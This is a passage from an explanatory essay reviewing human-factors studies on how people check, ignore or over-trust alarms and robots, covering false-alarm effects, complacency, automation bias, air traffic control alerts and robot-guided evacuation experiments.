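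The extra job removed most of this sensitivity. In the fourth experiment, the same drop in NPV raised checking only to about 9%, and even at an NPV of 72% people checked only about 30% of green lights. Making the check longer also reduced checks of green lights more clearly than checks of alarms. Checks of green lights may be easier to drop because a light that stays green does not interrupt anyone, so people have to remember to check it. This is worrying for a robot that sometimes misses hazards, because a busy person could keep responding sensibly to its reports but stop checking for the hazards it fails to report.

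In all these comparisons, NPV alone may not explain the differences between groups, because the researchers varied the base rate, which also changed the PPV and the number of faults people saw. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious sign that false alarms affected how people treated green lights, but they did not design the experiments to test this.

### Did people check the right alarms?

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking at low PPVs "over-checking". We can test that description with the decision rule if we estimate how many points each check lost.

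In the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, participants sent about 75 orders per block when they could not check alarms and about 61 when they could. The difference of 14 orders was worth 21 points. Each block in these groups contained between 42 and 53 alarms, and participants checked most of them, so each check lost them roughly half a point. The estimate is crude because it compares different people in different experiments, and because participants also checked some green lights.

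Either kind of wrong decision left a participant 4 points worse off than a correct one. Under the rule, checking was therefore the best choice when PPV was between about 12% and 88%. The table applies this to the five groups.

| PPV | Expected loss from the better response without checking | Loss from checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 (ignore) | about 0.5 | Ignore, by a little |
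| 30% | 1.2 (ignore) | about 0.5 | Check |
| 50% | 2.0 (either) | about 0.5 | Check |
| 70% | 1.2 (act) | about 0.5 | Check |
| 90% | 0.4 (act) | about 0.5 | Act, by a little |

On these figures, participants were right to check alarms at a PPV of 30%, even though 70% of those alarms were false. Those who checked at 10% were over-checking, but they lost only about 0.1 of a point each time. Participants lost more at 70%, about 0.7 of a point on average for each alarm they acted on without checking. So people over-checked improbable alarms and under-checked probable ones, but in the second experiment they lost more points by under-checking.

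Over-checking is easier to see in the third experiment. If the loss from a check rose in proportion to the check's length, each check lost nearly a full point, and the range of PPVs at which checking was worthwhile shrank to roughly 22% to 78%. Checking at a PPV of 10% would then have lost about twice as much as ignoring the alarm, but most participants went on checking.

In the fourth experiment, participants checked significantly more at a PPV of 30% than at 70%. The two kinds of error had the same penalty, so a check was worth exactly as much at either PPV, whatever they lost by making it. Participants were more willing to accept a 30% chance of reworking a sound container than a 30% chance of letting a faulty one through.

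According to the abstract of *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey), ignoring alarms harms safety, but checking all of them reduces productivity. In a home, checking every alarm would interrupt people's evenings, which a household might reasonably accept for an oven but not for a robot that reports every open cupboard.

### Why people treat false alarms and misses differently

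The points scheme gave participants no reason to fear misses more than false alarms, so Manzey and colleagues offer two other explanations for the difference. Participants may have applied everyday beliefs about danger, encouraged by the story that they were running a chemical plant, where a missed fault sounds much worse than needless work. Or people may find a mistake more forgivable when it comes from following an automated system than from contradicting it.

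The second explanation would apply to all kinds of automated advice, including advice that has nothing to do with danger. *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, a 2013 paper by Günzler and Manzey from the same laboratory, compared the two explanations. Manzey and colleagues report that its first results supported a bias towards following the system, but they wanted more research before making such a broad claim.

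Participants checked about 40% of green lights when only 7% of them were wrong. This is hard to explain by a wish to follow the monitor, because letting a container with a green light pass without a check was also following it. When 10% of red lights were wrong, participants' most common response was to act without checking. Fear of missing a fault explains both results.

An experiment published in 2016 further supports this explanation. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurred grid of digits for one second, with a cue from an automated system about whether the grid contained a 3. Students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. Half the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm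 system, while the others thought they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

In one version of the system, "target" and "no target" reports were each right 80% of the time (a PPV and an NPV of 80%). Students using it still took a second look more often after "no target" than after "target", so they seem to have wanted more certainty before accepting an all-clear than before accepting an alarm.

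The cancer story increased second looks overall, but mainly among students whose system produced many false alarms. These students often rechecked both kinds of cue when they believed they were screening for cancer, and much less when they believed they were sorting tissue. The story made little difference with the other two systems. The reason is unclear, and Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution. Their neutral story was also imperfect, because students in both groups were searching for a 3, and failing to find one may feel like a miss even when the task is described neutrally.

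A robot that reports hazards presents everything it reports as dangerous, so people would probably check reports that are unlikely to be true more readily than the stakes justify, at least when they are not busy. They might also accept likely ones too easily.

### Does the cry-wolf effect appear outside the laboratory?

Air traffic control is a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect, because controllers get many false alerts and missing a real one could be disastrous. Their computers issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and a separate warning when an aircraft seems likely to fly too low.

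*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched computer records of 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities with voice recordings to see what controllers did. In centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings. In facilities that handle aircraft near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

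None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, which means letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers (a cry-wolf effect), but the unanswered alerts in their sample are not evidence that this had happened.

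Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested for the effect more directly in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They analysed 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false. The proportion varied from 28% to 58% between centres, so they could test whether controllers at centres with more false alerts responded worse to true ones. Those controllers left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that the controllers responded more slowly. As in the earlier study, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

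These two studies are weaker evidence than two fully independent ones. Wickens commented on the data analysis in the 2007 report, and both projects examined American en-route centres, so some of the data may overlap. Both studies are also observational, and controllers at different centres handle different traffic. But they show that a high rate of false alerts does not always make professionals ignore true ones.

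The most likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft, so they often know whether an alert is true by the time it appears. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared once people had something to check an alarm against. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers depended more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise. Unlike a controller, a woman doing a puzzle in another room has not been watching the oven, so she has to start her check from scratch.

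*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that air traffic controllers might disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The paper draws on 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace.

### How far the results carry over to robots

The Berlin participants were students at a computer, and the worst they faced was a smaller bonus. Real danger would probably make them check more if checking were safe, but it could just as easily make them check less if they had to enter a room that might contain gas.

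Their check was also unusually good because it always gave the right answer. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much a check must reduce uncertainty before people will use it. Acting on an alarm was also unusually easy. It took one click, which the researchers think may have inflated the share of people who acted without checking at high PPVs. Evacuating a building because of a robot's report is a much bigger step, and people might want to look first even if the robot is nearly always right.

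Participants also met several alarms a minute, whereas the robot in the careful household would report about once every two weeks, so the woman there is unlikely to find checking tedious.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) is somewhat closer to robots because it used a simulated drone. Pilots flew missions and searched the ground for targets. One group had no automated aid to watch the drone's own systems for failures, another had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, which is a fairly direct measure of checking, and the results broadly fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance. But the alerts concerned the drone's health, not a danger to the pilot, and pilots checked them by looking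 at another part of the display, which is a much smaller interruption than getting up to inspect an oven.

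## Why do people stop checking, or check without seeing?

When the Berlin students had time to check alarms, they kept checking them through 200 containers. In other experiments, people checked less as time passed, or kept looking at the evidence but failed to notice what it showed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and proposes one explanation for both.

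Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. A person may never look at the evidence that a report is wrong, or may look at it without taking it in. Either lapse can cause an omission error (failing to respond to a hazard that the system did not report) or a commission error (acting on a false report).

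Parasuraman and Manzey's model also explains how the problem can get worse with use. How closely a person monitors a system depends on the system's reliability and consistency, her attitude to technology, and what else she has to do. If she monitors it a little less, usually nothing bad happens, because the system is usually right. So she has no reason to go back to her old habits, and may monitor it even less. They compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from workplace safety research for what happens when people skip a precaution and get away with it. A failure makes her more careful again only if she notices it.

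### Attention moves to other tasks

The best-known demonstration of complacency is an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, participants had to spot it on the gauges themselves. The system corrected a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of faults for some participants, while for others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes, averaging about 72%.

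After about 20 minutes, participants using a system with constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for participants using a system with variable reliability. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made little difference, which is odd if people simply adjust their monitoring to how often a system fails.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for the misses in the main experiment, since watching gauges is duller with nothing else to do. More likely, steering and fuel management drew attention away from the gauges, just as a third job reduced checking in the Berlin plant. Similarly, a woman absorbed in a puzzle has less attention left to notice an oven that her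 robot fails to report.

### Each correct report makes the next check seem less useful

Someone who checks a system ten times and finds it right each time may feel that she wasted ten checks. Under the decision rule she is partly right, because a check is worth less as the probability of an error falls. Checking less can therefore be reasonable, but people may cut back too much or too little.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tracked the eye movements of 65 engineering students using a newer version of the same simulator. Sixteen engine faults occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. Four groups had an alarm that flagged 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults, depending on the group, and never gave a false alarm. A fifth group had no alarm. The researchers told students with an alarm that it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

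Students with the two best alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Students whose alarm flagged only 11 faults looked at the gauges more and more, and by the end they were monitoring much as if they had no alarm. The groups differed in this way only while the alarm was silent. The distinction between compliance and reliance predicts this, because these alarms missed some faults but never gave false alarms.

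*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, also reports how many of the alarm's misses the students caught on their own.

| Faults the alarm flagged | Unflagged faults that students caught | All faults caught by alarm and student together |
|---|---|---|
| None (no alarm) | 73% | 73% |
| 11 of 16 | 75% | 91% |
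| 12 of 16 | 71% | 92% |
| 14 of 16 | 58% | 93% |
| 15 of 16 | 51% | 96% |

The fall from 75% to 51% was not statistically significant, although it looks like complacency. The best alarm missed only one fault per block, so the 51% is based on 39 faults across 13 students. The last column also shows the opposite pattern. Students with better alarms may have caught a smaller share of the alarm's misses, but there were fewer misses to catch. Every group with an alarm did clearly better than the group without one. Wickens and Dixon (2007) found the same trade-off when they combined 22 studies. People and automation together detected more as the automation became more reliable, even if people tended to miss more of its errors.

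Longer experience with a very reliable system doesn't seem to make people better at catching its misses. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) in which people spent three sessions of about 100 minutes with systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the system, the fewer of its misses people caught and the longer they took to catch them. Their performance did not improve over the sessions.

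### When is checking less a mistake?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, objected to calling any of this complacency without further evidence. If a system rarely fails, a sensible person will rarely check it and will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not show that she checked too little. In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki, he argued that researchers should compare how often people look with how often they should. He later called people complacent if they looked less often than the optimal rate, sceptical if they looked more often, and "eutactic" if they looked at the optimal rate.

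A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a robot watches a cellar for leaks, but its sensor occasionally breaks without any sign. Let *r* be the chance of a breakdown on any day, *d* the average loss for each day that the breakdown goes unnoticed, and *c* the loss from going down to test the sensor. If someone tests it every *T* days, the tests lose her *c*/*T* per day. A breakdown goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, so breakdowns lose her about *rdT*/2 per day. The total is smallest when the two losses are equal, which gives

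*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*))

With *c* at 2, *d* at 100 and one breakdown in 100 days, she should test the sensor every two days. If a better sensor breaks only once in 400 days, she should test it every four days. She has halved her checking without becoming complacent. But if an experimenter secretly disabled the sensor for one day, she would miss the failure three times out of four on this schedule, and a researcher who counted only missed failures would record her as a poor monitor.

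This objection applies to the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked, and did not calculate how often they should have looked. Participants who caught a third of the failures were probably monitoring too little, because others caught 82% with a system whose average reliability was between the two constant levels. But those others may have steered less accurately as a result, and the experiment did not specify how much a missed fault mattered compared with a steering error.

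Onnasch and colleagues tracked directly where students looked, citing Moray and Inagaki as their reason, but they told the students only that all three tasks were equally important, which isn't enough to derive an optimum. The Berlin chemical plant experiments come closest to meeting Moray's demand, because their points scheme assigned a value to each error and to the time each check took. Judged by that scheme, people checked improbable alarms too often and probable ones too rarely.

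Parasuraman and Manzey largely accept the principle. In their account, monitoring counts as complacent only if it falls below some standard and visibly affects performance. They are less strict than Moray about where the standard comes from, and many of the experiments they review use a comparison group instead of an optimum.

### A robot that feeds the cat

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how checking changes when the system is a robot. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine a 28-day safari holiday while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a day safari, where they looked at jungle pictures and learned interesting facts, and a tedious car journey to a village. In the village they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat and, if it had not, call relatives for help. The robot worked perfectly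 for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

Participants checked an average of 3.2 times in the first week, 2.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Their average trust rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.8 by the end of the third week. In the week of the failures, the average number of checks went back up to 2.6, but this was too late for 64 of the 110 imaginary cats.

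The participants had less evidence for their growing trust than they may have realised. They saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, and on other days they saw jungle pictures whether or not the robot was working. By the end of the third week, the average participant had therefore seen about eight successful feedings, not 21. A robot that failed one day in five, independently each day, would still pass eight checks in a row about 17% of the time.

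Ullrich and colleagues describe the result as overtrust, meaning the use of a system beyond its actual capabilities. They acknowledge that critics might call the test unfair, because anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. This is close to Moray's objection to charges of complacency. The experiment doesn't fully answer it, because nobody can say how many tedious car journeys participants should have made to check on an imaginary cat.

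However, the rules did partly set a standard for how often to check. Ullrich and colleagues told participants that the cat could survive two and a half days without food, and that they had to call for help after the second missed feeding. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would therefore have protected the cat however unreliable the robot was. Participants checked slightly less often than that, even at the start.

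The averages probably also combine participants who checked often with others who had almost stopped. If everyone had checked on random days at the week-four rate, about a quarter would have made no check during the three days of failure. Even if only the first two of those days left time to save the cat, about 40% would have failed to check in time, but the actual death rate was 58%.

Before the trip, participants saw customer reviews of the robot, either enthusiastic or disappointed, and a video in which it prepared the food correctly or got it wrong. The video affected trust more. Participants who saw the robot fail initially rated it 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed, and a gap of about one point remained in the third week. Good reviews raised initial trust only from 4.7 to 5.3, and the difference disappeared after a week of experience.

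Neither the reviews nor the video significantly changed how often participants checked or how many cats died. The video moved trust ratings by three points but had no clear effect on behaviour. Prior information may still affect checking. The effect of the reviews on the number of checks only just missed statistical significance, and 64% of cats died after the successful video, against 52% after the failed one. With 110 participants, a difference of that size could be real or due to chance.

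The robot in this experiment gave no hazard reports, so the results concern reliance on its silence. The experiment was also a game, and people might drive to the village more often for a real cat. Participants rated the robot as only moderately realistic. Pet owners lost fewer cats than other participants (51% compared with 63%), but this difference was not significant either.

### Sharing the job with a machine

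People may also check less because they feel that someone else is already doing the job. Psychologists call this social loafing, or putting less effort into a task on a team than one would alone. In a review of research on human teams, Karau and Williams (1993) found more of it when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions hold for someone who rechecks a reliable robot's work.

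Cymek and Manzey (2022) found this kind of loafing between people. Two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the second person learned that the first made almost no errors, they checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who did the whole job alone.

The evidence for robots is less clear. In 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with coloured cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. People with a robot partner tended to report making less effort, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes.

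Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, used a task closer to checking a robot's reports. Over about 90 minutes, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they spent on it. About half the students worked alone. The others searched boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, marking the defects in red. The students had watched the real robot move over a tray of boards, but the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

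Panda marked every defect in the first 240 images. In the last 80, it marked 19 defects and missed five. Students who worked after Panda found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board throughout, although the researchers had expected Panda's partners to search less. Both also sped up at the same rate, from about 19 seconds per board at the start to 11 at the end. On a questionnaire, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

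This makes social loafing a doubtful explanation, at least in the sense of people deliberately leaving work to the robot. The red marks may have caused the difference. After 240 images in which every defect had a mark, students could have learned to look for red marks instead of cracks. Students who worked alone saw no marks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a robot partner from that of the marks. Researchers could separate the two by showing both groups the same marks and telling one group that ordinary software had made them.

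The difference is also less certain than it looks from the reported p-value of .029. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a p-value of about .07 on a two-sided test, so Cymek and colleagues appear to have used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because they registered their prediction in advance, but the result is still based on five defects and 42 people.

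Even if the effect is real, it does not mean the students would have done better without the robot. If they left Panda's correct marks in place, the team found about 22 of the last 24 defects. Students working alone found about 80% of defects across the experiment, equivalent to about 19 of 24. Had Panda's partners searched as attentively as the students who worked alone, the team would have found about 23, or four more than a student alone. On these numbers, searching less attentively lost about one of those four.

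The study partly meets Moray's demand. It recorded participants' looking behavior, and the group that worked alone shows how many of the five defects a careful search would find. But it didn't assign a value to a missed defect or to the effort of searching, so it can't establish that Panda's partners were wrong to become less attentive after the robot had correctly marked 72 defects in a row.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

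Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants paired with Panda kept moving the window over the boards but thought less about what they saw. They did not measure mental effort directly, so this is an inference from the missed defects. Other studies have also found that people can look normally and still miss things.

In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), an automated assistant gave people a wrong diagnosis. Some opened all the information they needed to detect the error but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. Similarly, most of the experienced pilots in a simulated flight studied by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

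These results make it hard to measure verification by watching whether people check. An eye-tracker would record that the pilots had checked the display. A camera in the kitchen would record that the woman had gone to look at the oven, even if she glanced at the dial while thinking about her puzzle and saw what the robot had told her to expect. The Manzey experiment is unusually informative because the researchers knew exactly which information a person needed to verify the diagnosis, and could compare that with what people opened and what they then did. The experiment therefore has a standard for what people should check, but not for how often checking is worthwhile.

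### The false engine fire

The studies so far mostly concern hazards or defects that a machine missed. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied what pilots do when a machine reports a hazard that isn't there (*Automation Bias*, 1998). In their experiment, 25 professional pilots flew a simulator modelled on a modern airliner. During one flight, a message on the cockpit display warned of an engine fire, but the engine's other readings were normal and the additional warnings that accompany a real fire were absent.

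Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire, they answered that the fire message would not be enough to diagnose a fire without other signs, and that it would be safer to reduce the engine to idle and watch it. They therefore did not meet their own standard for checking. If they had believed that the message alone justified a shutdown, their choice might have been reasonable, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft and most airliners can fly on one engine. Their standard covers only this decision, not how often pilots should check such messages in general.

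When asked afterwards how they had reached their decision, about two-thirds of the pilots recalled at least one further sign of fire that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues called this "phantom memory". The pilots seem to have filled in the missing details from their knowledge of what usually accompanies an engine fire. It is unclear whether they did so during the flight or only when explaining their decision later. Either way, people can sincerely report having verified a warning when they had nothing to verify it against. Researchers therefore cannot rely on asking people whether they checked a robot's report.

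Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that people check less when they feel responsibility lies partly with the machine. But the researchers found this pattern only by comparing pilots after the experiment. When they tried to make some pilots feel more accountable by telling them they would have to justify their performance, it had no significant effect.

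A second person in the cockpit did not help much either. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with pilots flying alone. The crews made similar errors and also remembered signs of fire that had not been there. The second pilot was not a fully independent check, because both pilots read the same message on the same display and knew what a fire should look like.

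A later experiment compared false information with missing information. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process with an automated aid. The aid was right for several trials, then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. People could see that they had to find the fault themselves when the aid gave no diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis looked just like the earlier correct ones, so they had no obvious reason to start looking.

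## What do people do when the robot contradicts their own observation?

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had evidence against the fire message on their own display, but many seem not to have registered it. Sometimes the conflict is more obvious. A robot may point someone towards one exit when she knows of another, or insist on something she remembers differently. How far she should defer to the robot depends on how likely she was to see or remember correctly. Someone who can see the oven dial pointing to "off" should be harder to persuade that the oven is on than someone who vaguely recalls turning it off.

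Researchers have studied conflicts between a robot's report and a person's own observation in a staged fire, a simulated drone war, a video about a medicine reminder and a virtual street patrol. In the first three, people followed the robot more often than not, and the researchers called this overtrust. Whether that label is fair depends on what the participants knew and whether they could check the robot's report.

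### A guide robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot during an emergency. Each volunteer first followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, most of the volunteers were college students, nobody had told them the study's real purpose, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half the participants in the main experiment saw the robot go into the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one.

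While the volunteers filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway, which set off a smoke alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs. They could leave that way or follow the robot's directions, but they could not check first whether either route was clear. The experiment therefore measured compliance and gave people little chance to verify anything.

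All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that two other people never left the room and that the researchers removed two more from the study. The group of 13 is also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, all 13 would follow it about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that most people will follow such a robot in these conditions, but not that nearly everyone will.

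The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the study's 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the other 16 people must have included 11 who followed it and all five who did not. Most people who saw the robot point to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but they were only a handful, because the 16 were divided between several variations.

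### Why did they follow it?

According to Georgia Tech, the researchers guessed that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Some participants mentioned the sign on the robot's side when explaining why they followed it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers worry that people believed in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. Robinette told MD+DI that when people have little time to decide, they tend to trust technology to serve its stated purpose.

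The same group's virtual experiments offer some support for the role of time pressure. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that a single mistake could cause a large loss of trust in the group's earlier experiments. In another set of experiments, described in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. People in the group's simulations turned away from robots that had failed, while people surrounded by smoke did not. But the simulations differed in more than smoke and urgency. The virtual robots had no physical presence, and an explicit choice about whether to use the robot may prompt people to think about its record. To isolate time pressure, researchers would need to keep the robot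 and the building the same and change only the alarm.

Participants may also have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. A volunteer at a university can reasonably assume that nobody will put her in real danger, and the experimenters had asked her to follow this robot a few minutes earlier. Most participants said afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to mislead people. The second answer is about the people behind the robot. Such trust would be a poor reason to dismiss the whole result, because people in an ordinary office might trust whoever installed the robot in the same way. If trust in the experimenters were the whole explanation, participants should also have obeyed when the robot pointed to the dark room, but some did not.

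Another possibility is that participants thought the fault had passed or no longer mattered. The robot had got lost while escorting them to a meeting, but now it only had to stand still and point. It had also lit up and raised its arms, as if it had begun the job its label described. A person could reasonably conclude that it was good at evacuations despite being bad at finding meeting rooms. People still followed the robot in trials where an experimenter announced that it had broken down, which counts against this explanation. But even in those trials, the robot was visibly working again by the time of the alarm.

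The smoke gave participants another reason to follow the robot. It was in the hallway they had come through, so the familiar route might have led towards the fire. They had never seen the back exit and had seen nothing that contradicted the robot's claim about it. Engadget describes the robot's route as passing through the smoke too, so it was not obviously safer. Still, someone who knows only that there is smoke, and that a robot built for evacuations is pointing elsewhere, does not have strong evidence against the robot. It is more surprising that participants ignored the route they knew, because in real fires people sometimes pass nearby emergency exits to reach the entrance they came in by.

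The dark room is a better test of direct contradiction, because participants could see that the robot was pointing somewhere useless. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

An earlier simulation suggests that familiarity with the building also matters. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 volunteers escape a fire in a virtual shopping mall seven times, six of them with a robot that pointed to one of three exits. Everyone followed the robot at least twice, and five people followed it every time. But six wrote that they followed it only until they understood the layout, then took whichever way seemed fastest. Four said they stopped trusting it when it passed a clearly marked exit on the way to a more distant one. The volunteers were all male students at their own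 computers, and some were probably tired of the task by the seventh run. Still, their comments describe a sensible policy of relying on the robot until they knew enough to do without it.

### A robot's opinion about something seen for a moment

It is hard to say how good the participants' own evidence was in the staged fire. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) could measure this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* because they knew the right answer to every question they asked.

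Participants controlled an armed drone in a simulation. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half had a tick, which marked enemies, and half had a tilde (~), which marked civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

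The robot agreed with half of each person's first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of which were right. Participants did not know this. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. They were not told during the task whether any answer was correct. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

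The 135 students in Experiment 1 reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their missile decisions also went against their first identifications in 61.9% of disagreements. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed.

That fall applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. People kept nearly all their answers when it agreed, so accuracy in those rounds should have stayed at about 72%, which would make the overall drop about nine percentage points. UC Merced's news release *Study* (2024) says that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, but the published figures are the share of disagreements that ended in a reversal, not the share of people who ever reversed.

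Participants' initial confidence averaged 66 for answers they kept after a disagreement and 49 for answers they reversed. They were also more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, so their memory gave them some protection. But if first answers were as accurate in the disagreement rounds as elsewhere, the published figures imply that people still reversed about 53% of their right answers, compared with about 72% of their wrong ones.

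The result cannot show that participants failed to check, because the symbol was gone. They could look at the unmarked photograph for as long as they liked, but it did not show whether the symbol had been a tick or a tilde. Apart from their own memory, the robot was their only source. The experiment therefore measured how people take advice when they cannot verify it. To study checking, the researchers could have let participants replay the images in exchange for a few points, much as Wiczorek and Meyer did with their grids of digits.

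### When was it reasonable to give way?

Only two answers were possible, so whenever the participant and the robot disagreed, one of them was right. Let *a* be the share of her first answers that are right and *q* the share of the robot's opinions that are right. If their errors are independent, the probability that the robot is right when they disagree is

*q*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *q*))

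This probability is above one half exactly when *q* is greater than *a*. A participant who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer whenever she thinks the robot is better at the task than she is. If she is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time, she should believe that the robot has a 78% chance of being right when they disagree.

In the actual experiment, *q* was 50%, so the best policy was to ignore the robot. But participants had reasons to think *q* was much higher. The robot had said it was built for such images, and remembering whether a picture contained a tick sounds easy for a machine with a camera. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot and themselves on a five-point scale. On average, they gave the robot 3.78, close to "good", and themselves 2.85, just below "fair".

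Participants could have learned little about whether the robot was guessing from how often it disagreed with them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred a fault this way, but even a perfect robot would disagree half the time with a person who was guessing. Suppose a participant knew that she was right 72% of the time. A robot with 95% accuracy would disagree with her in about 30% of rounds, compared with 50% for a robot that guessed. Six disagreements in 12 rounds would then be only about three times as likely with the guessing robot, and she would have this evidence only at the end. Participants did not know their own accuracy, so they could infer even less.

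The pattern of confidence also fits this rule, because *a* varies from round to round. Someone who saw one symbol clearly and barely glimpsed another should defer to the robot about the second but not the first. Participants did overtrust the robot, but they did so by setting *q* too high, largely because of how the researchers presented it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people defer to a machine they believe is competent than that they defer to one they know is poor.

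Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the robot's competence, rather than merely obeying it or trying to get along with it. But participants gave these ratings after the 12 rounds, so those who had repeatedly followed the robot might have rated it as intelligent to make sense of their own choices.

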